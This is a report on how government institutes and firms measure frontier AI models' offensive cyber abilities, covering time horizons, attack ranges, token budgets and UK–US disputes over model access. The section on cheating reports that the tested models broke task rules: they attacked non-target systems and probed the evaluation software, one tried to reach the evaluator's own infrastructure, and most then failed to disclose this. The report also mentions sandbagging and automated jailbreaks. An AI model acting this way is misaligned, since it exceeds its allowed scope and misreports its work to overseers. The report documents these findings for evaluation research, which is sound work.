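Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, and H is the 50 per cent horizon. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero, so success and failure are equally likely. The slope shows how much less reliable the model becomes each time the task length doubles. The evaluator takes the model's passes and failures on tasks of known length and chooses the H and slope that make those results most likely.

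A hypothetical model with a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 would have an 80 per cent chance of success on a task of about 3.1 hours. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. If t is the task length in hours, log₂(8 ÷ t) must equal 1.386, so 8 ÷ t is about 2.61 and t is about 3.1. The model would have a 73 per cent chance on a four-hour task and a 27 per cent chance on a sixteen-hour one.

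If the slope were 0.5 instead of 1, the model would still have a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon would be only about 1.2 hours. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon could therefore be very different for anyone who needs the model to succeed most of the time.

### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI estimates a doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) came out. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows almost threefold in a year, compared with almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

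AISI tested whether the shorter estimate depended on one unusual model by leaving out each model in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. This supports the estimate because METR uses different tasks, but both analyses include some of the same models, so a large improvement by one developer would affect both.

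Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, largely because its tasks were too easy for the two models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

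Near-perfect scores make a model's horizon hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on where the model starts to fail. Suppose a model passes six ten-hour tasks, with one attempt at each, and the slope is again 1. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 100 hours would pass all six about 81 per cent of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,000 hours about 99 per cent. The six passes therefore make a short horizon unlikely but put hardly any upper limit on it.

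AISI keeps the token budget low so that models fail often enough for the horizon to be measured. This allows a fair comparison with older models under the same limit, but the horizon then understates what the newest models can do. The shortage of expert timings for the longest tasks adds error, because the newest estimates depend on those tasks. It is safe to say that the horizon has been doubling in months rather than years, but a precise doubling time that includes the spring 2026 models would be unreliable.

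### Irregular's tasks and scenarios

Irregular's own tests show a similar gap between skills and whole attacks. Its private Atomic Tasks each test one basic skill, such as breaking a piece of cryptography. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored close to zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60 per cent by late that autumn. Irregular changed the scaffolds as well as the models over this period, so the rise does not come from the models alone.

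The same models still did badly at longer operations. They could write a correct command and suggest a sensible next step, but they lost track of the network or kept going down a blocked path. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that recent models had mostly mastered the company's single tasks, but no tested model had solved any of its new scenarios.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds these scenarios. Its staff study a real incident and draw an attack tree, a diagram of the choices open to the attacker and what each one requires. They then build a new network around the tree, so a model cannot succeed by remembering a published case. Some scenarios have simulated employees, whose roles affect whether they fall for a trick, and monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions. AISI's first two ranges had neither. Irregular admits that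 its simulations cannot fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour.

In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on limited tasks but solved none of the scenarios, while the other two models did better. These results support the decision to test skills and scenarios separately, since the limited tasks alone would not have revealed the main difference between the models.

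By September 2026, models were getting better at the scenarios too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, reports an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On the single-skill tasks, it scored 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion was the only skill that hardly changed, with Astra scoring 52 per cent and Sol 51.

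### Agents and people on the same puzzles

Human completion times help rank tasks, but they do not show whether a model lets unskilled people do something they couldn't do before. To test this, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran an earlier study in which novices and more technical users had up to eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

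Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each task in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for all of them. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

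The second study used newer, better models, and its agent could act on the target system itself, whereas a chatbot's user has to type the commands. The results do not show how much each change contributed to the difference. The researchers also stood in for the novices in the second study, so nobody has yet measured whether real beginners would manage as well. Many probably would, because the agent required so little input from its user.

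Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that another model had already made on the same target. This suggests that a partly repaired system would be easier for an attacker to break into again. It also means that evaluators need to restore the target after every attempt, or the next model will get credit for progress it did not make.

### From a range to a real network

After Mythos's success in April, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

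The lack of defenders could change a result greatly. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. An agent that makes no technical mistakes would complete all 32 only 19 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would complete them 72 per cent of the time. Evaluators do not know the figure for any real company, and it depends on how quickly staff react and how detectable the agent's actions are. Irregular's flat evasion scores suggest that models have not been improving at stealth as fast as at breaking in, though this is one company's result for two models.

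An agent on a range with a planted route can be sure that a way in exists, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a network and find nothing. But a real network could be easier in one respect, because it may have old, forgotten systems that nobody would think to put in a simulation. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that tests with known solutions are repeatable but are limited by the routes their builders planted or documented. Irregular instead uses real, current software and hardware, gives the model a goal and plants nothing.

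Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, which is much closer to real attacking than finding a flaw planted by a challenge's builder. But Irregular recorded no success against fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier. These zeros are difficult to interpret because, without a known solution, nobody can be sure that a challenge is possible. The difficulty ratings, which Irregular predicts in advance, are also doubtful, because Sol scored 14 per cent on the easy challenges, 15 on the medium and 17 on the hard.

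### Zero Energy

AISI's own attempt at a harder test is Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, and automatic protection runs on the machines. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI did not plant a route for it to find.

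Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

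Even a perfect record over 12 runs is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but these models can clearly do the task reliably. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about how a system worked, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges.

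The result weakens the objection that models only succeed when someone has left them a route. It does much less to answer the objection about defenders, because Zero Energy had automatic protection but no person or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with real-time incident response, so this range covers only part of that plan.

The network also had technical limits, according to Help Net Security. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well inside its virtual machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

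A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. AISI had meant them to break into the machines on the outside of the network first. It counts the result as a compromise from inside the network, and plans to test the next version with models starting both outside and inside it. The perfect scores do not show how often these models would have got in from outside.

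Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, as saying the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this judgement on the weaknesses the NCSC commonly sees in British companies. It seems reasonable, because a company that nobody is watching at night is similar to a range without defenders. AISI treats the scores as a minimum, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them.

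## How test conditions change the score

A model's cyber score depends on the test conditions. The evaluator chooses the tools, the instructions, the token budget, the number of attempts and what to do when the model cheats. These choices can make the same model look much stronger or weaker. AISI and its partners have measured the effect of several of them since 2025.

### The network's joint exercise

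An international network of government AI institutes published the results of its third joint testing exercise in July 2025. Members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK took part. According to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants focused more on how to test agents than on how well the models did, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

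Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Members tried using two AI models to judge the agents' behaviour, but the models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly avoid this problem because ordinary software can check the flag.

The UK led the cyber half of the testing. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. Australia also had help from outside organisations, including Mileva Security Labs and the national science agency's Data61, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the members used CAISI's version of one task set.

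*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two openly released models, which they called Model E and Model F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. Every institute started with the same settings, which were ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, tools for running system commands and Python code, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied some settings while keeping the others fixed.

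| Setting | What the institutes compared | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Cybench and Intercode | Largest effect: Model E succeeded on about two-thirds of Intercode attempts and a tenth of Cybench attempts |
| Temperature | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Token budget | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
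| Instructions | The standard prompt and two that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | All tools, no Python tool, no command-line tools | No significant effect |
| Attempts | One to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

Some settings had effects that the success rate did not show. Without the Python tool, agents often found that they could still run Python from the command line, but on Intercode, Model E's token use rose about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. With a tighter budget, many of these attempts would probably have run out of tokens and counted as failures.

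Model E used up its tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the budget hardly helped, because in more than half of its attempts the model restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F more often ended its attempts early. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that ran out of tokens would have succeeded with more.

Some failures were partly the evaluators' fault. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40 per cent of Model F's failed cases and 13 per cent of Model E's. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Better models might have worked around most of the faults, but the scores may still be too low.

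Seah and colleagues recommend trying a few settings on a small sample of tasks first, setting the token budget above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved. In their summary, they mistakenly name Model F as the model that got worse at higher temperatures, but their detailed results show that it was Model E.

### Larger budgets for newer models

Seah and colleagues warned that better models might need more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI and Irregular tested this on models released before and during November 2025, and AISI published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran part of its own private task set. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, each a cycle of the model acting and receiving the result.

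A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it would lose access to its earlier work long before it had used 50 million tokens. AISI addressed this with compaction, which shortens the record of earlier steps, and Irregular used a similar method.

Older models improved with larger budgets too, but their gains were smaller and tailed off sooner. The newer models kept improving with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were not solved by any model until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This is probably only about six tasks, if AISI used the 71 that appear in a later paper. But they are likely to be among the hardest, which matter most to a government looking for new dangers.

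In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40 per cent, so improving the score through larger budgets alone quickly becomes expensive.

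Individual runs were still cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with the 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, far less than commissioning a new range.

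Irregular proposed choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too low for finding the hardest task that a model can do. A well-funded attacker might spend more.

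Using two task sets makes the main finding more convincing. If AISI's tasks happened to reward long, repetitive work, that would not explain why Irregular saw a similar pattern on its own tasks. Each organisation could keep its tasks secret. But the two sets may share some biases, because Irregular helped build AISI's advanced tasks. The results also can't be compared on one scale, because some turns use far more tokens than others. Both sets had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

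### Which tasks benefit from more tokens

AISI researchers then looked at whether larger budgets also help outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares seven benchmarks. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused AISI's results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. The cyber results therefore overlap with the March study and don't independently confirm it.

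The researchers measured how fast each model's score was still rising at the highest budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This gives the percentage points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. A curve counted as flat if the result was below 1 percentage point. All ten models were still improving on the 71 cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, by Folkerts and colleagues, made an earlier comparison on AISI's two ranges and found that no model had levelled off.

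The threshold of 1 is low. A model gets 355 attempts, five at each of 71 tasks, and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put it above the threshold. The term "still improving" can therefore describe a model whose score is rising steeply or one with only a couple of late successes.

The effect of a larger token budget varied widely across the other benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues think extra tokens help most when a model can try something, check it and try again. Hacking fits this description well, because an exploit usually either works or doesn't.

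The rules for submitting answers also affect the score. In the cyber tests, the models were told whether each flag was correct and could continue if it was wrong. The researchers had no cyber results without this feedback, but they compared results with and without it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not.

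An evaluator can also divide a budget into several shorter attempts. Splitting it into ten raised the average result on HealthBench from 50 to 78 per cent, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse. The researchers did not test this on cyber tasks. It would probably work badly on a long cyber range. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts probably wouldn't produce a single complete attack.

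The token budget affects how fast AI appears to be progressing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 per cent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, for example, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

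Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by finding the point where extra tokens no longer help a model solve more tasks.

### Ten attempts at 10 per cent

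Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. If it makes ten attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Two reports could therefore correctly give the same model's result as 10 per cent and 65 per cent, depending on whether they measure success per attempt or at least one success in ten.

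The calculation does not work if the 10 per cent is an average over different tasks, because the model may never solve some of them. In the network's exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, so retrying would help only with those 45.

The same problem arises with real networks, because the attacker doesn't know whether there is a way in. Suppose the model can find no route into half of all networks and has a 20 per cent chance per attempt on the others. Its average success rate per attempt is still 10 per cent, but it has only about a 45 per cent chance of getting into a randomly chosen network within ten attempts.

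Attempts on a real target also affect each other. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* notes that a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route. If every failure has a 20 per cent chance of ending the attack for good, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed only about 34 per cent of the time over ten tries, compared with 65 per cent if the attempts were independent. But an attacker might also find a password during a failed attempt and use it in the next one, which would raise the odds. Evaluators prevent both effects by resetting the network each time, so the 65 per cent figure applies only to the test, and the figure for a real target could be higher or lower.

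A low success rate can still be worrying when attackers have many targets. A model solved one of Irregular's cryptography challenges in only 1.7 per cent of its attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. A criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can move on after a failure, but the first few attempts matter much more to a spy agency that wants to get into one particular ministry unnoticed.

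### When the model breaks the rules

A model that completes a task may have done so by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The rules of a hacking task limit which systems the model may attack and how. AISI did not tell any model to cheat, and it counts an action as cheating whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

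All five models that AISI checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a number consistent with five attempts at each of AISI's 95 narrow tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos is probably too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

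The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, a model tried to reach AISI's own infrastructure from outside. AISI used a second AI model to read the full record of each run and find these attempts. Its staff improved this monitor over several rounds and tested it on cheating they had found by hand. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the rates are minimums.

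When asked, the models did not reliably disclose their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough to detect it either, because Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40 per cent of cases.

These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which failed. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge cheating has not inflated any of its published scores. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of its own Cybench logs. This is far below AISI's rates, but AISI's rates include failed attempts, so the difference does not show that cheating is less common in American tests.

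CAISI distinguishes between finding the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, and exploiting a weakness in the automated scoring. On some cyber tasks, models crashed the server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI also uses AI reviewers and gives them a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, plus a category for any new ones.

Evaluators have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. For example, a model might succeed honestly in 50 of 100 runs, succeed by cheating in 12 and fail in 38. Its score is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 62 per cent if it counts as success, and about 57 per cent if the evaluator excludes the 12 cheating runs.

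The choice of how to count cheating can matter much more for a time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

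Counting all cheating as failure in cyber tests can understate the danger. Unlike copying the answer from a website, breaking into the computer running the test demonstrates a good deal of hacking ability, even though the model attacked the wrong target. It makes sense to leave both kinds of cheating out of the main score and describe the break-ins separately. Evaluators can also fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and run the task again. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang reported that agents' success rates on CVE-Bench, a public cyber benchmark, fell after two such fixes. A model's scores on the old and new versions of a test can therefore differ even if the model hasn't changed.

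### What another government needs to know

If a government hears that a model scored 40 per cent on another country's cyber tests, it can't do much with the number alone. It first needs to know the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. It also needs a description of the scaffold, including the tools, the instructions, the compaction method and whether the model could retry after a wrong answer.

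An evaluation report should give scores at several token budgets. If the score was still rising at the highest budget, a reported 40 per cent is a minimum. Evaluators should compare models under the same budgets and rules, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. For tasks that no model solved, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence that a model can't solve the task than failure after spending $2. Token counts are useful alongside the cost because prices change.

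The other government also needs the number of tasks and attempts, an interval around the score, and the results for each task, even if the tasks have to stay secret. Evaluators should also explain how they decided when to stop testing. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, so some tasks may have many more attempts than others.

An evaluation report should state how the evaluators looked for cheating and broken tasks, how many cases they found and how they scored them. If possible, it should also give the score under the other scoring rules. Two governments that can't share their secret tasks can still run a public set such as Cybench on the same model with the same settings. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, they should look for a difference in their set-ups before comparing anything else.

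## How evaluators get access to models

Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so only the developer can decide which version an evaluator tests, and when. The evaluator can still choose the budget, the tools and the scoring rules. Outsiders send the model text and get text back, and how much they can learn about its hacking ability depends on what else the developer allows.

### What each level of access allows

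| Access | What a cyber evaluator can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the released model to do | Whether a failure comes from the safeguards or from a lack of skill |
| Early release candidate | Roughly how capable the model will be at launch, while the developer can still change its plans | Whether the final version will behave the same way |
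| Safeguards switched off | How much of an attack the model can carry out | How hard it would be for an attacker to get past the safeguards |
| Internal reasoning | Why an attempt failed, and sometimes whether the model cheated | Anything the model does not write down |
| Model weights | What the model can do after extra training in hacking | What the developer's own filters and monitoring would block |

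A developer can grant early access and access without safeguards separately. An evaluator might get a model with its safeguards on weeks before launch, or a version without them months after launch.

A release candidate is a version that the developer will launch unless it finds a reason not to. The developer may keep training the model after giving it to evaluators, which can change the results. For example, only the later version of Mythos Preview finished the Cooling Tower range. Pre-release scores therefore need to be checked against the version that people use.

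Help Net Security reported that for its Zero Energy tests, AISI had versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. If a developer does not provide such a version, the evaluator has to break the safeguards itself, which takes time, and the score will be too low if the attempt only partly works. AISI has become better at breaking safeguards, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) even against the best-defended systems.

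Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer may hide this text from ordinary users or show them only a summary. An evaluator who can read it may be able to tell whether a model got stuck or chose to stop, which could help reveal deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. But the written reasoning is often incomplete. AISI found that Opus 4.7 wrote none for most of its cheating actions.

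An evaluator who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own machines. They could then train it further on hacking tasks and keep those tasks out of the developer's logs. A developer has reason to refuse to share the weights, since anyone who copies them has the product.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four non-governmental organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its internal systems. This is more access than a normal test requires. Depending on the project, it can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points. A cyber evaluator could use a series of checkpoints from training to see when a skill first appeared. The four organisations will mostly study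 whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, so the agreements may add little to what outsiders know about models' hacking ability.

### Fitting the tests into a release

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s three-tier testing scheme from 2024 was an attempt to get useful results before a launch date. Testing started with a few days and extended to several weeks if the results were worrying. AISI said the automated tests in the first tier gave it little confidence that it had seen the most a model could do. In the second tier, staff adapted their prompts and tools to the model, tried new attacks and looked closely at individual successes and failures. The third tier could include studies of whether people did better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

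The scheme saves effort on models that are not dangerous, but a mistake in the first tier can mean that the later tiers are never run. AISI recognised this risk in 2024. Its later work on token budgets provides an example, because a quick round with a small budget would have missed the tasks that models solved only with a very large one.

The automated tests have also become slower. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take AISI about two days if run all at once, but three weeks if run one after another. The computing capacity a developer provides can therefore matter as much as the date it hands over the model. Staff also need time to read the transcripts and look for cheating.

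AISI now tests some models before and after launch. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026 but did not publish the Zero Energy result until December. That was too late to inform the decision to launch, although other companies and the NCSC could still learn from the result. The December publication also covers GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is unclear whether AISI had access to that model before its release.

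AISI argued in 2024 that evaluators should ideally test at more points than this. They could test a model during training, once it outscores the best existing model on general tests. They could test again when the developer adds web search or lets customers train the model further, or when outsiders find a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards. Any of these can change what an attacker could do, even without a new model.

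### What the agreements promise

Britain's access began with a June 2023 speech in which Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share research and access to models. By December they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025, after the American institute had become CAISI, Britain's AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as an ongoing voluntary collaboration.

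Google DeepMind's December 2025 memorandum is mainly about research. DeepMind announced it in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) as an expanded partnership on "foundational security and safety research". The company's provision of models for testing is related but separate. The agreement that AISI announced with Microsoft on 5 May 2026 deals with testing more directly. It covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can cope with AI risks.

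These public descriptions list subjects for cooperation, but they do not set a minimum testing period, require the developer to switch off its safeguards, or specify whether AISI needs permission to publish a bad result. The agreements themselves may contain such terms.

Ministers also don't disclose which models AISI has access to. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, that the government gave no "running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing worrying, decided that the findings were too sensitive to publish, or never received the model.

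### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That same month, however, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that any foreign person would need a licence to use the new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that officials imposed this rule without a review by other agencies. The government later lifted the controls, but it had shown that it could cut off foreign users with a single letter.

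Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to a group of American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and was in daily contact with companies, including Anthropic. He also wrote that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint, *White House wants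 US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

That defence is reasonable if the aim is to track the most advanced hacking ability, since one leading model can show roughly what its rivals will soon be able to do. It is much weaker for safeguards, because AISI would not learn from testing Astra how easily someone could get past the protections on Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

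The official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing that model. This is possible, because the White House reportedly wanted to test models first and did not ask for a permanent ban. But if an American review lasted until launch day, AISI would lose its chance to test the model before release, as it would under a ban.

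It is also uncertain whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint said that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, according to *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story. The government therefore probably had some influence over who got the model, but this does not show that it told Anthropic to exclude AISI.

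The US administration soon dropped its request, The Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Narayan, now the minister for AI, then announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

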